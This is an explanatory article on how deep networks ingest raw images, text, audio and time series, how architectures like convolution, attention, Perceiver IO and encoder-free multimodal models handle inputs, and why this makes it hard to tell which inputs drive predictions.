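# How deep networks take images, text and time series as input, and why it is hard to tell which inputs drive their predictions

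## What changes when a model reads raw arrays instead of chosen variables?

Most current image recognition, machine translation and text generation uses deep neural networks, as does a growing share of forecasting. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. It takes in an *input array*, a grid of numbers indexed by height, width and colour for an image, or by time and variable for a set of weather readings. Text goes in as a sequence of encoded word pieces. The *architecture* is the layout of the network's operations, which stays fixed during training.

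Earlier statistical models mostly took a smaller input, a table of named columns that someone had chosen. Using the raw array saves the work of choosing columns, and it usually gives better predictions for images, sound and text. It also leaves to training several decisions that a person used to make, which are easiest to see in the older models.

### A table with named columns

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues use a table of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its 46 columns include age, temperature, blood tests, a history of asthma, and findings that someone had read from a chest X-ray, such as a collapsed lung. The task is to predict whether a patient died, as 10.86% did. Good predictions would let a hospital admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

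Suppose a designer picks five of the columns and fits a logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability of death, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·age + *b*₂·asthma + *b*₃·temperature + *b*₄·urea + *b*₅·cancer

The left side is the log-odds of death, which is zero when death and survival are equally likely and increases as death becomes more likely. Fitting the model means finding the six values of *b* that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

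This designer has control over how inputs connect to outputs in three senses, which will need names:

- **Selection.** The designer chooses what enters. A patient's address cannot affect the prediction, except so far as one of the five columns happens to carry the same information.
- **Form.** The designer fixes the shape of each effect. Here every effect is a straight line on the log-odds scale, and an extra year of age adds *b*₁ whatever the patient's temperature.
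- **Inspection.** Once the model is fitted, a person can read each coefficient, and can change it.

A designer who chooses a model's variables can also transform them to suit the model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), a standard textbook, uses body temperature as an example. Risk rises as temperature moves above or below 37°C, so a linear model can't capture the relationship with a single coefficient for temperature. It can if the designer replaces temperature with its distance from 37°C. When income is used to predict loan repayment, an increase from nothing to $50,000 matters more than one from $1 million to $1.05 million. Taking the logarithm of income mostly corrects for this.

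Being able to inspect the model mattered a good deal in the pneumonia work. An earlier project on the same problem, in the 1990s, tried several kinds of model, and one that produced explicit rules included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule is dangerous as a guide to who can safely stay at home. The logistic regression contained the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma, and correcting it took a single change to that weight, making it zero or positive.

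The project had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate. On one of its datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem by deleting that column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar problems they contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have rated them as safe to send home.

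Some models that use named variables are simple enough to calculate on paper. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reproduces the ATRIA score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A woman of 70 with diabetes gets three points for her age, one for her sex and one for the diabetes, and a total of five is low risk. If she also has a history of high blood pressure, she can see that this adds a sixth point and moves her to intermediate risk.

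### Turning images, text and series into tables

A photograph doesn't come with named variables, so for decades practitioners computed them from the pixels. According to Zhang and colleagues, computer vision researchers before 2012 usually collected a dataset, preprocessed it using some knowledge of optics and geometry, ran a standard feature extractor over it, and passed the result to a simple classifier. One such extractor, the histogram of oriented gradients, divides the image into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. These measurements become the variables. For text, practitioners used one variable for each word in a vocabulary, holding the number of times the word occurs. For a time series, they used lagged values, such as yesterday's reading and the reading from the day before.

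The statistician Leo Breiman worked on two such problems as a consultant in the 1970s. One was to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from seven years of weather data (Breiman 2001, *Statistical Modeling*). The table had more than 450 variables because it included readings from several days back. The team ran large linear regressions, discarded variables, added squares and products of the ones that remained, and discarded again. The final model gave too many false alarms, and Breiman calls the project a failure.

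The other project went better. It aimed to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a list of how often fragments of each molecular weight turn up when the compound breaks apart. Molecular weights in the database ran from 30 to over 10,000, so the lists varied in length, and standard methods were hard to adapt to them. The researchers studied how chlorine shows up in a spectrum and wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that applied to a spectrum of any length. A decision tree built on the answers was 95% accurate, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

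Hand-designed features could work very well when somebody understood the subject and had the time, but they discarded information before fitting began, and no later step could recover it. Word counts are the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Edge histograms discard most colour information, and a lagged table goes back only as many days as its designer chose to include. Even the pneumonia data have such a gap. When Caruana and colleagues plotted risk against heart rate, they found no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero, for "normal", so no model could learn whether a patient at 110 was worse off than one at 60.

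### What a neural network computes

The alternative is to let training produce the features as well. A small network with one intermediate, or hidden, layer computes

**h** = σ(**W**₁**x** + **b**₁),  *output* = **W**₂**h** + **b**₂

Here **x** is the input as one long list of numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by its own weight for that input, adds up the products and adds a constant. The function σ is nonlinear, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the results. A deep network stacks many such layers.

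Without σ, the two layers would collapse into a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. Because of σ, an input affects a hidden unit's value only while the unit's total is above zero, and that total also depends on all the other inputs. The effect of one input can therefore grow, vanish or change sign as the others change. This makes the network flexible, but it also means that no single weight gives an input's effect the way *b*₂ gave the effect of asthma.

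Training begins with a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer; the squared difference is a common choice. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), describes the usual method. It averages the loss over all the training examples, calculates how that average *R* would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers *R*. If φ stands for all the weights, one step is φ ← φ − λ∇*R*(φ), where λ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step, often many thousands of times. The method doesn't specify which inputs should matter, so any weights that lower the loss are acceptable.

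Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that training can find a feature a person might have designed. They take an image of six by eight pixels with a black band on a white ground, and detect the band's edges by subtracting from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, which is a filter with the weights 1 and −1. They then start from two random weights, supply only the image and the desired result, and run ten steps of gradient descent, which produces weights of 1.05 and −0.92. The same thing happens on a large scale. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin over systems with hand-designed features, and some of the filters in its first layer resembled traditional hand-designed filters.

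What becomes of inspection is clearest when the inputs still have names. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model with one input gives

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both numbers can be interpreted directly. A pupil with an average grade in Portuguese is predicted to get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each additional point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77. The researcher then fits a three-layer network to all the available columns, and the mean squared error on pupils held back for testing drops from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the extra columns, so a larger linear model would have gained from them too. But a given weight in the network's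 first layer may now raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. The researcher still controls selection, because they chose the table, but loses most of the control over form and inspection.

### An image of 150,528 numbers

With an image, the designer also stops selecting individual variables. Image networks commonly take 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Feeding them all into a plain hidden layer of 256 units would take about 38.5 million weights in that layer alone. (Practical image networks use layouts with fewer weights, such as convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole picture.) The designer still chooses to use a photograph, but the network receives everything in it, including the animal, the grass behind it, the light, the marks the camera leaves, and whatever else tends to accompany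 the right answer in the training pictures.

None of the 150,528 numbers means anything alone. Pixel 40,112, counting row by row from the top, is the sixteenth in row 180, low down near the left edge. It may be part of a paw in one photograph and carpet in the next, and it would have shown something else if the photographer had stood a step to the right. A logistic regression can be fitted to raw pixels, but it assumes that brightening this pixel changes the odds of "dog" by the same factor in every photograph. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is odd, because a photographic negative of a dog still shows a dog. What a pixel contributes depends on the pixels around it, and nobody knows a transformation that could be applied by hand to fix this, as taking the distance from 37°C does for body temperature.

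It is therefore of little use to ask what effect pixel 40,112 has in any image model, simple or deep. People want to know the effect of the paw or the carpet, but each is a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, in a different place in each image, and no single input variable represents it.

### How much control do simple models give?

We can learn less from a linear model's coefficients than its simple equation suggests. The pneumonia table contains both blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, two substances that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the two, suitably scaled, always rose and fell exactly together, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the predictions, so weights of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2 would all fit equally well. A reader who saw the third pair would conclude that creatinine protects against death. Real measurements are not perfectly correlated,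 so the data favour one split over another, but often only weakly, and a fresh sample of patients may reverse a coefficient's sign.

For the same reason, leaving out a variable does not always remove its effect. In the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect that, as with asthma, these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. If a designer deleted the asthma column, part of its effect might shift to those two variables.

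Breiman complains that statisticians kept reading coefficients as facts about the world when they are facts about the model. He recalls a study of university salaries that people accepted as strong evidence of sex discrimination because the coefficient for gender was statistically significant, though nobody had shown that a linear model suited the data. Two competent statisticians can fit different models to the same dataset, pass all the usual checks, and reach different conclusions about which variables matter. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30 candidates, and several of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of each other. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that the data alone are not enough to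 determine which of the models produced them. Neural networks have the same problem, and D'Amour (2021) connects the effect to recent machine-learning research on models that are equally accurate but process the data in substantially different ways.

A doctor can compare two rival regression equations, see that one relies on creatinine and the other on urea, and form an opinion about that choice, but can't do the same with two lists of 38.5 million weights. When the data already consist of named variables, choosing a readable model may sacrifice little accuracy. Rudin and Carlson argued in 2019 that deep learning led in computer vision but had no lasting advantage on most other problems. The pneumonia data fit their view. Logistic regression scored an AUC of 0.843, and the best of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared, which is also readable, scored 0.857.

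## How can one kind of network accept images, text and time series of any size?

Every patient in the pneumonia table has the same 46 columns, but photographs differ in size, sentences differ in length, and a weather record grows every hour. A plain hidden layer, called a dense layer, can't take inputs of varying size. It has a separate weight for every pairing of an input number with a hidden unit, so the number of inputs has to be fixed before training starts. Dense layers also need a lot of weights for images. A layer with 1,000 units needs about 150 million for a 224-pixel colour image, and 600 million if the image doubles in width and height.

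A network can accept an input of any size by applying the same small set of weights to each part of it. Convolution applies them at each position in a grid, recurrence at each time step, and attention to each pair of elements in a collection.

### Convolution and recurrence

Take a convolutional layer whose filters cover three by three pixels. It starts in one corner of the image with nine pixels, or 27 numbers. It multiplies these by 27 weights and adds up the products. Then it moves one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same 27 weights, until it has covered the whole image. For one filter, the result at row *i* and column *j* is

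*y*(*i*, *j*) = σ( *b* + Σ *w*(*r*, *s*, *c*) · *x*(*i* + *r*, *j* + *s*, *c*) )

where *r* and *s* each run over −1, 0 and 1, *c* runs over the three colours, *b* is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The edge detector with weights near 1 and −1 that Zhang and colleagues trained is a smaller filter of the same kind.

A layer usually has many filters, so that training can fit each one to a different pattern. With 64 filters, it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights, plus 64 constants. This count doesn't depend on the image's height or width, so the same weights work on small and large images. A larger image takes more arithmetic and produces a larger grid of results. If the task needs one answer per image, the network can average each filter's results over all positions, which gives 64 numbers regardless of image size. The layer has far fewer weights than the dense layer,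 but sliding its 64 filters over a 224 × 224 image still takes about 87 million multiplications, more than half as many as the dense layer needs.

Convolution assumes that a filter need only combine neighbouring pixels and can treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. These assumptions suit photographs but suit other data less well, as Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues point out in *Perceiver* (2021). Sound has one dimension instead of two, so the filters have to slide along time only. The points that a self-driving car's laser scanner returns don't lie on a regular grid. With the standard tools of the time, a designer had to rework the architecture whenever the kind of input changed.

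Recurrence is an older way to handle sequences. The network keeps a list of numbers called the state, **h**, and updates it at every time step *t* from the previous state and the new reading **x**:

**h**ₜ = σ(**A** **h**ₜ₋₁ + **B** **x**ₜ + **b**)

Suppose a weather station sends 20 readings an hour and the state has 100 numbers. Then **A** has 10,000 weights, **B** has 2,000 and **b** has 100, and the same 12,100 weights work for a record of one day or ten years. But the state must keep anything from last Monday that matters today through every update in between, using the same 100 numbers. The updates also have to run one after another, so they can't make full use of hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once.

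### Attention and position codes

Attention works on tokens. A token is one element of the input sequence, such as a word piece, a patch of an image or a stretch of a time series, encoded as a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is mostly a stack of attention layers. After each attention step, it applies the same small dense network to each token separately.

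An attention layer multiplies each token's vector **x** by three matrices of trained weights to get three new vectors, the query **q** = **Ax**, the key **k** = **Bx** and the value **v** = **Cx**. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token *j* by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

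*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₗ / √*d*),  *output*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. For all tokens together, the formula is softmax(**QK**ᵀ/√*d*)**V**. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the output is 67% of the first token's value plus 24% of the second's and 9% of the third's.

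The sizes of **A**, **B** and **C** depend on the length of the vectors, not on their number, so a layer with vectors of 512 numbers has the same weights for ten tokens as for ten thousand. The attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ, however, depend on the input, whereas a convolution always combines a pixel with its neighbours using the same weights for every image. Most of a token's attention weight may go to the previous word in one sentence and to a word three paragraphs back in another.

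The drawback is that the layer compares each of its *M* tokens with all *M*, which takes *M*² comparisons. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if each pixel were a token, a single layer would need about 2.5 billion comparisons.

Like word counts, attention ignores order. Without information about position, a transformer gives "dog" the same output vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". Transformers therefore add a position code to each token, a set of numbers that encodes where the token came from. Jaegle and colleagues scale each position *x* to lie between −1 and 1, then attach *x*, sin(*f*π*x*) and cos(*f*π*x*) for a range of frequencies *f*. The low frequencies distinguish the left of a picture from the right, and the high frequencies distinguish neighbouring pixels. With ten frequencies, each pixel gets 21 extra numbers for its row and 21 for its column.

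One of their experiments shows how completely attention depends on these codes for spatial information. The team attached the codes to the pixels of ImageNet photographs and then rearranged the pixels, so each pixel kept the code for its original position. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, dropped from 73.5% accuracy to 39.4% because pixels that belonged together were no longer side by side. A Vision Transformer, which combines small squares of pixels before applying attention, dropped from 76.7% to 61.7%. The Perceiver, which applies attention to single pixels, scored 78.0% both times. A convolution identifies neighbouring pixels by their places in the array, while the Perceiver receives their positions as part of the data and has to learn how to use them during training.

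Position codes can use clock time instead of counting positions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, do this for video and sound, so a frame at two seconds and a sound centred on two seconds get the same time coordinate. If the codes counted frames, the same clip would get different codes at 10 and at 30 frames per second. The researchers trained their model mostly on videos of 5 to 30 seconds, and they report that it also works on videos several times longer.

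### How text, images and series become tokens

For text, a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up a trained vector for each one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the vocabulary of the Gemma 4 models as 262,000 entries. In the 12-billion-parameter version, each vector has 3,840 numbers, so the lookup table holds about a billion weights. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "2026" enters as four tokens, while a common word may enter as one. When a whole word enters as one token, the network doesn't receive its spelling and can learn it only indirectly.

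Another option is to use the bytes in which a computer stores the text. There are only 256 possible bytes, they can represent any language or symbol, and the spelling is visible. But the sequence gets about four times as long, and full attention then needs about 16 times as many comparisons.

The network turns an image into tokens by cutting it into square patches. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and the same matrix of trained weights turns each patch's numbers into a vector of the required length. (This is a convolution with a 16-pixel filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.) With 196 tokens, each layer makes 38,416 comparisons, instead of the 2.5 billion it would make if every pixel were a token. A 448 × 448-pixel image gives 784 tokens and uses the same matrix.

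A time series is split into tokens in the same way, with each window of consecutive readings becoming one token. Thirty days of hourly electricity demand make 720 readings, or 30 tokens of 24 hours each. If the designer also has hourly temperatures, each token can hold both series for one day, which makes 30 tokens of 48 numbers. Alternatively, each series can have its own tokens, which makes 60 tokens of 24 numbers. When the series share tokens, the projection mixes demand and temperature before attention begins, whereas only attention can combine them when their tokens are separate. Designers of forecasting models that accept covariates (series supplied alongside the one to forecast) have the same choice.

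After this step, an image patch, a word piece and a day of electricity demand are each a vector of the same length, say 3,840 numbers, so one transformer can process a sequence that contains all of them.

### Perceiver IO: read, process, write

Cutting the input into tokens was partly a way to reduce the computation attention requires. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind tried to reduce it enough to apply attention directly to pixels and bytes. Their network, the Perceiver, uses a small set of extra vectors called latents, which start from trained values that are the same for every input. The queries come from the latents, and the keys and values come from the input. Each latent therefore receives a weighted average over the whole input, and the network never compares input elements with one another. With *M* input elements and *N* latents, this takes *M* × *N* comparisons. All further layers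 work only on the latents, at *N*² comparisons each, so a network with *L* such layers needs *MN* + *LN*² comparisons, where an ordinary transformer needs *LM*².

On ImageNet, the Perceiver took 50,176 pixels as input and used 512 latents, and its best version had 48 latent layers. Reading the pixels once takes about 26 million comparisons and the 48 latent layers take another 13 million, while 48 layers of full attention among the pixels would take 121 billion. Since 512 latents may be too few to hold everything useful, the network can read the pixels again between latent layers, which takes another 26 million comparisons each time. The Perceiver's accuracy was 78.0%, about the same as the published figures for ResNet-50 (77.6%) and the Vision Transformer (77.9%).

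The original Perceiver could only output a category. Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver IO*, extended it to outputs of any shape. Their network has three stages:

1. **Read.** Attention maps the input, an array of *M* vectors, to *N* latents.
2. **Process.** A deep stack of attention layers updates the latents.
3. **Write.** The designer supplies one query for each output element, and each query takes a weighted average from the latents.

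The queries describe the output the designer wants. A query for restoring a missing byte contains the code for that byte's position in the text. Estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames takes one query per pixel, made from the pixel's position and colours. Naming the object in a photograph takes only one trained query.

The language experiment is the clearest test of whether a network can work without a tokenizer. The team hid 15% of the words in text from Wikipedia and the web and trained models to fill them in. It then adapted the models to GLUE, a collection of English tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and compared them with BERT, a transformer from 2018.

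| Model | Input | Vectors in each layer | Layers | Weights | Operations | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 word pieces | 512 | 12 | 110 million | 109 billion | 81.1 |
| BERT | 2,048 bytes | 2,048 | 6 | 20 million | 130 billion | 71.5 |
| Perceiver IO | 512 word pieces | 256 | 26 | 223 million | 119 billion | 81.2 |
| Perceiver IO | 2,048 bytes | 256 | 26 | 201 million | 113 billion | 81.0 |

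For 2,048 bytes and 256 latents, reading takes 2,048 × 256, or about 524,000 comparisons. The 26 latent layers take 26 × 256², or 1.7 million, and writing takes at most another 524,000. Full attention among the bytes would take 26 × 2,048², or 109 million, about 40 times as many. The overall saving is smaller because comparisons are only part of the computation, but it still makes room for 26 layers. With a similar amount of computation, the byte version of BERT could have only six narrow layers.

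Perceiver IO did about as well on raw bytes as BERT on word pieces, 81.0 against 81.1, with about the same computation. It had nearly twice as many weights, because the team matched the models on operations rather than size. Jaegle and colleagues state in the abstract that Perceiver IO outperforms BERT without tokenization, which is true of two other versions that both scored 81.8. One was larger and used more than twice BERT's computation, and the other was the same byte model adapted to eight GLUE tasks together instead of one at a time. The byte-level BERT that scored low was a much smaller network, because full attention over bytes takes so much computation, so its score is little evidence about whether bytes are a worse input in themselves.

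Perceiver IO also did well at estimating motion between frames, although it lacks the built-in machinery that specialised networks use to match points in one frame to points in the next. On the harder version of Sintel, a standard test that uses an animated film, its average error was 2.42 pixels, compared with 2.57 for RAFT, a leading specialised network. Its error was higher than RAFT's on KITTI, another standard test, which uses driving scenes (4.98 pixels against 4.23).

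A further experiment trained the network to compress video, sound and a label into at most 784 latents and reconstruct all three. The input was about 50,000 small patches from 16 video frames, 30,000 audio samples, and a label for the activity in the clip, one of 700. The team hid the label half the time during training, so that the network also had to learn to predict it from the video and sound. When the loss gave most weight to the video and sound, the network classified about 10% of clips correctly. With more weight on the label, accuracy rose to 45%, but the reconstructed video got worse. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference in which information the latents kept came from the loss.

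### Separate encoders and late fusion

Most builders of large multimodal models, which take several kinds of data, reused networks they already had instead of adopting this design. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which starts with a language model trained on text, an image encoder trained on images, and an audio encoder trained on sound. An encoder here is a whole network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors. A small connector, often a single matrix, converts these vectors to the length of the language model's tokens, and some further training adapts the parts to each other.

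*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists several models with large encoders. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, uses 400 million of its 5.6 billion weights for images and 460 million for audio.

Researchers call this arrangement *late fusion*, because each kind of data goes through its own network before the model combines them. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, express it with an encoder *E* and a connector *P* for each input *m*. Leaving out the part that produces the output, their formula for an image and a sound is

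late fusion: LLM( *P*₁(*E*₁(image)), *P*₂(*E*₂(sound)) )

early fusion: Transformer( *T*(image) ∪ *T*(sound) )

In *early fusion*, *T* only cuts the data into tokens, and a single transformer does everything else. An and colleagues also distinguish mid-fusion, where separate encoders remain but the model they feed is built to handle several kinds of data jointly. Sun and colleagues instead count any model with separate encoders in front of a language model as late fusion. This includes some models in the Qwen vision-language family, which An and colleagues put under mid-fusion.

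A separate encoder affects control over inputs because it determines what information reaches the language model. In most of the Gemma 4 models, the encoders' weights stay frozen while the language model trains. If the image encoder gives two pictures the same vectors, the language model can't learn to tell them apart, even if that would improve its predictions. Hand-designed features also limited what information a model received, but an encoder's selection comes from earlier training and isn't documented. Early fusion removes the separate encoder, so one training run adjusts all the processing from the pixels to the answer.

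In their May 2026 survey, An and colleagues still describe separate vision encoders as the dominant choice for image understanding, but two open-weight models from that summer process both images and audio without separate encoders.

### Gemma-4 12B and Inkling

Gemma-4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. One matrix multiplication turns each patch's 6,912 numbers into a token of 3,840 numbers. The model adds a code for the patch's horizontal and vertical position and rescales the result. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, this step has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder with 550 million. A token has fewer numbers than its patch, so it loses some detail, and training determines which. The loss may be small because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

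Sound is simpler still. The model takes the raw waveform, at 16,000 samples a second, in 40-millisecond windows of 640 samples, and another matrix turns each window into a token of 3,840 numbers. Because the token has more numbers than the window, this step need not lose any information. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) specifies that a recording of *N* samples becomes *N*/640 tokens, rounded up. A minute of speech is therefore 1,500 tokens. The windows need no extra position code because the transformer already encodes the order of its tokens.

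Google made the change because running separate encoders before the language model adds delay and splits up the memory, according to its *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*. The results suggest that the model lost little accuracy on images. On MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 69.1%. The smaller E4B, which has encoders, scored 52.6%, and the larger 26B model scored 73.8%, so the 12B's score is about what its size would suggest. In translating spoken German into English, however, the 12B scored 41.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while E4B scored 42.0 with a language model well under half the size. The missing audio encoder may have lowered the 12B's score, but Google did not publish a comparison that changes only the encoder.

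The other model is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for any one token. It cuts images into patches of 40 by 40 pixels and passes each patch through a small four-layer network. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), these layers merge neighbouring pixels step by step until one vector is left for the patch.

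Inkling's input software converts the raw waveform into a mel spectrogram, which measures how much energy a short stretch of sound has in each of several frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, to match human hearing. The software rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels. The model then looks up a trained vector for each rounded measurement and adds the vectors to form one token. The mel spectrogram is a hand-designed feature that Gemma-4 12B drops. Sun and colleagues, who keep it too, say that audio models have repeatedly done better when their first steps suit the statistics of sound, such as the overtones that link distant frequencies.

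Inkling's attention layers account for position by computing a fourth vector alongside the query, key and value, and using it to adjust each score according to how far apart the two tokens are. Thinking Machines Lab found that this worked better on long sequences than the more common rotary embedding, which encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors.

"Encoder-free" is a matter of degree. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement uses the term for Inkling, but its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls the four-layer patch network an encoder. Neither Inkling nor Gemma-4 12B has a large network trained separately on one kind of data, although Harwath and colleagues find that the early layers of Gemma-4 12B and of a smaller version of Inkling come to work much like one.

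### What people still fix by hand

People still decide much about these models' input before training begins. They set its resolution, range and order instead of selecting variables by meaning, and these choices also determine what can affect a prediction.

Sampling rate limits what a model can detect. Sound sampled 16,000 times a second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so neither Gemma-4 12B nor Inkling can detect a worn bearing's 10,000-hertz whine in a properly filtered recording, however the model was trained. Video is sampled far less often. In one of Google's demonstrations, Gemma-4 12B answers questions about five minutes of a conference talk from one frame per second, so a half-second gesture may not appear in any frame. Hourly averages likewise hide a five-minute surge in demand from a forecasting model.

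Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. Halving the side of a patch gives four times as many tokens and about 16 times as many comparisons in a layer with full attention. Designers therefore cap the number of tokens. Google's image tests of Gemma 4 use at most 1,120 tokens per image, which with 48-pixel patches covers about 2.6 million pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has to be shrunk to fit, and small print may become illegible. Thinking Machines Lab enlarges smaller images when it evaluates Inkling, up to double their width and height. At double size, a picture originally 600 pixels across spans 30 patches instead of 15, so the network processes four times as many tokens for the same information.

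The position of the cuts is also arbitrary. If 24-hour windows of electricity demand start at midnight, each evening peak lies inside one token. If they start at seven in the evening, a boundary may split the peak, and the model has to combine the two parts through attention.

A network that can run on inputs of any length won't necessarily work well on all of them. The model card recommends images between 40 and 4,096 pixels on each side and recordings of up to 20 minutes, and Inkling's context window, the longest sequence it supports, is a million tokens. These limits come from memory, computation and the lengths that occurred in training, not from the attention formula.

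The order of the tokens also matters, because most language models, including Gemma-4 12B, let each token draw only on tokens that come before it. Gemma-4 12B expects text first, then images, then audio, so its audio tokens can take information from the images but not the reverse. Sun and colleagues instead alternate segments of video with the matching segments of audio, and argue that this makes it easier to learn which sound goes with which event. For live conversation, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a system that alternates between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output, so that it can listen while it speaks.

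## Which connections does the architecture fix, and which does it leave open?

Token order is one of several design choices that determine, before training starts, which parts of the input can affect which parts of the network. A designer can leave a connection out, make it run in one direction only, or force many connections to share the same weights. These restrictions hold whatever values training gives the weights. The architecture leaves all other connections open, and training determines whether the network uses them and for what.

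### How much of the input can affect a result

The receptive field of a result inside a network is the part of the input that can affect it. In a network of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a result in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A result in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 results from the first, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so after *L* layers the receptive field is 1 + 2*L* pixels across, or 21 pixels after ten layers.

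At this rate it would take 112 layers to cover a 224-pixel image. Designers get there sooner by having some filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of two), which doubles what each later layer adds. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula

*r* = 1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1) · *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₗ₋₁

where *k*ₗ is the width of the filters in layer *l* and *s*ₗ is their stride. It gives 212 pixels for VGG-16, a network from 2014, and 483 for ResNet-50, from 2015. With 483 pixels, each result in the last convolutional layer can depend on every pixel of a 224-pixel image.

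Influence within the receptive field is very uneven. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by the number of paths from each pixel to the result. With ten layers and one filter in each, the central pixel of the 21 × 21 square has about 80 million paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and most of it comes from a region about 11 pixels across. With forty layers, the full receptive field is 81 pixels across but this region is only about 21, because the width of the bell curve grows with the square root of the number of layers. Random starting weights produce roughly the same shape. Luo and colleagues also found that this region can grow during training, so the designer fixes only its maximum size.

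An attention layer has no such limit, because each token can draw on every other in a single step. But to save computation, many transformers restrict most of their layers to a window of nearby tokens. Gemma-4 12B has 48 layers and a window of 1,024 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model card that covers the whole Gemma 4 family. Five of every six layers use the window, and the sixth is global. Stacking windowed layers extends their reach in principle, as it does for convolutions, but MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach stays at about one window however many layers there are. Information gets diluted at each step, and each layer adds its input to its output, which gives more weight to the information already there. Long-range connections therefore depend mostly on the global layers.

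### One-way connections and shared weights

Most language models also have a causal mask, which stops a token from drawing on later ones. Before an attention layer turns its scores into weights, it sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight zero. Since every layer does this, information can't pass from a later token to an earlier one through a chain of layers. In "the dog bit the man", the vector for "dog" is the same whatever the dog bit. Without the mask, the model could copy each next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

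When the text comes first, the mask lets a question affect how the network processes a picture, but not the reverse. Google DeepMind's model card recommends putting images before the text and any audio after it. In either order, the answer's tokens come after all the input, so they can depend on any of it.

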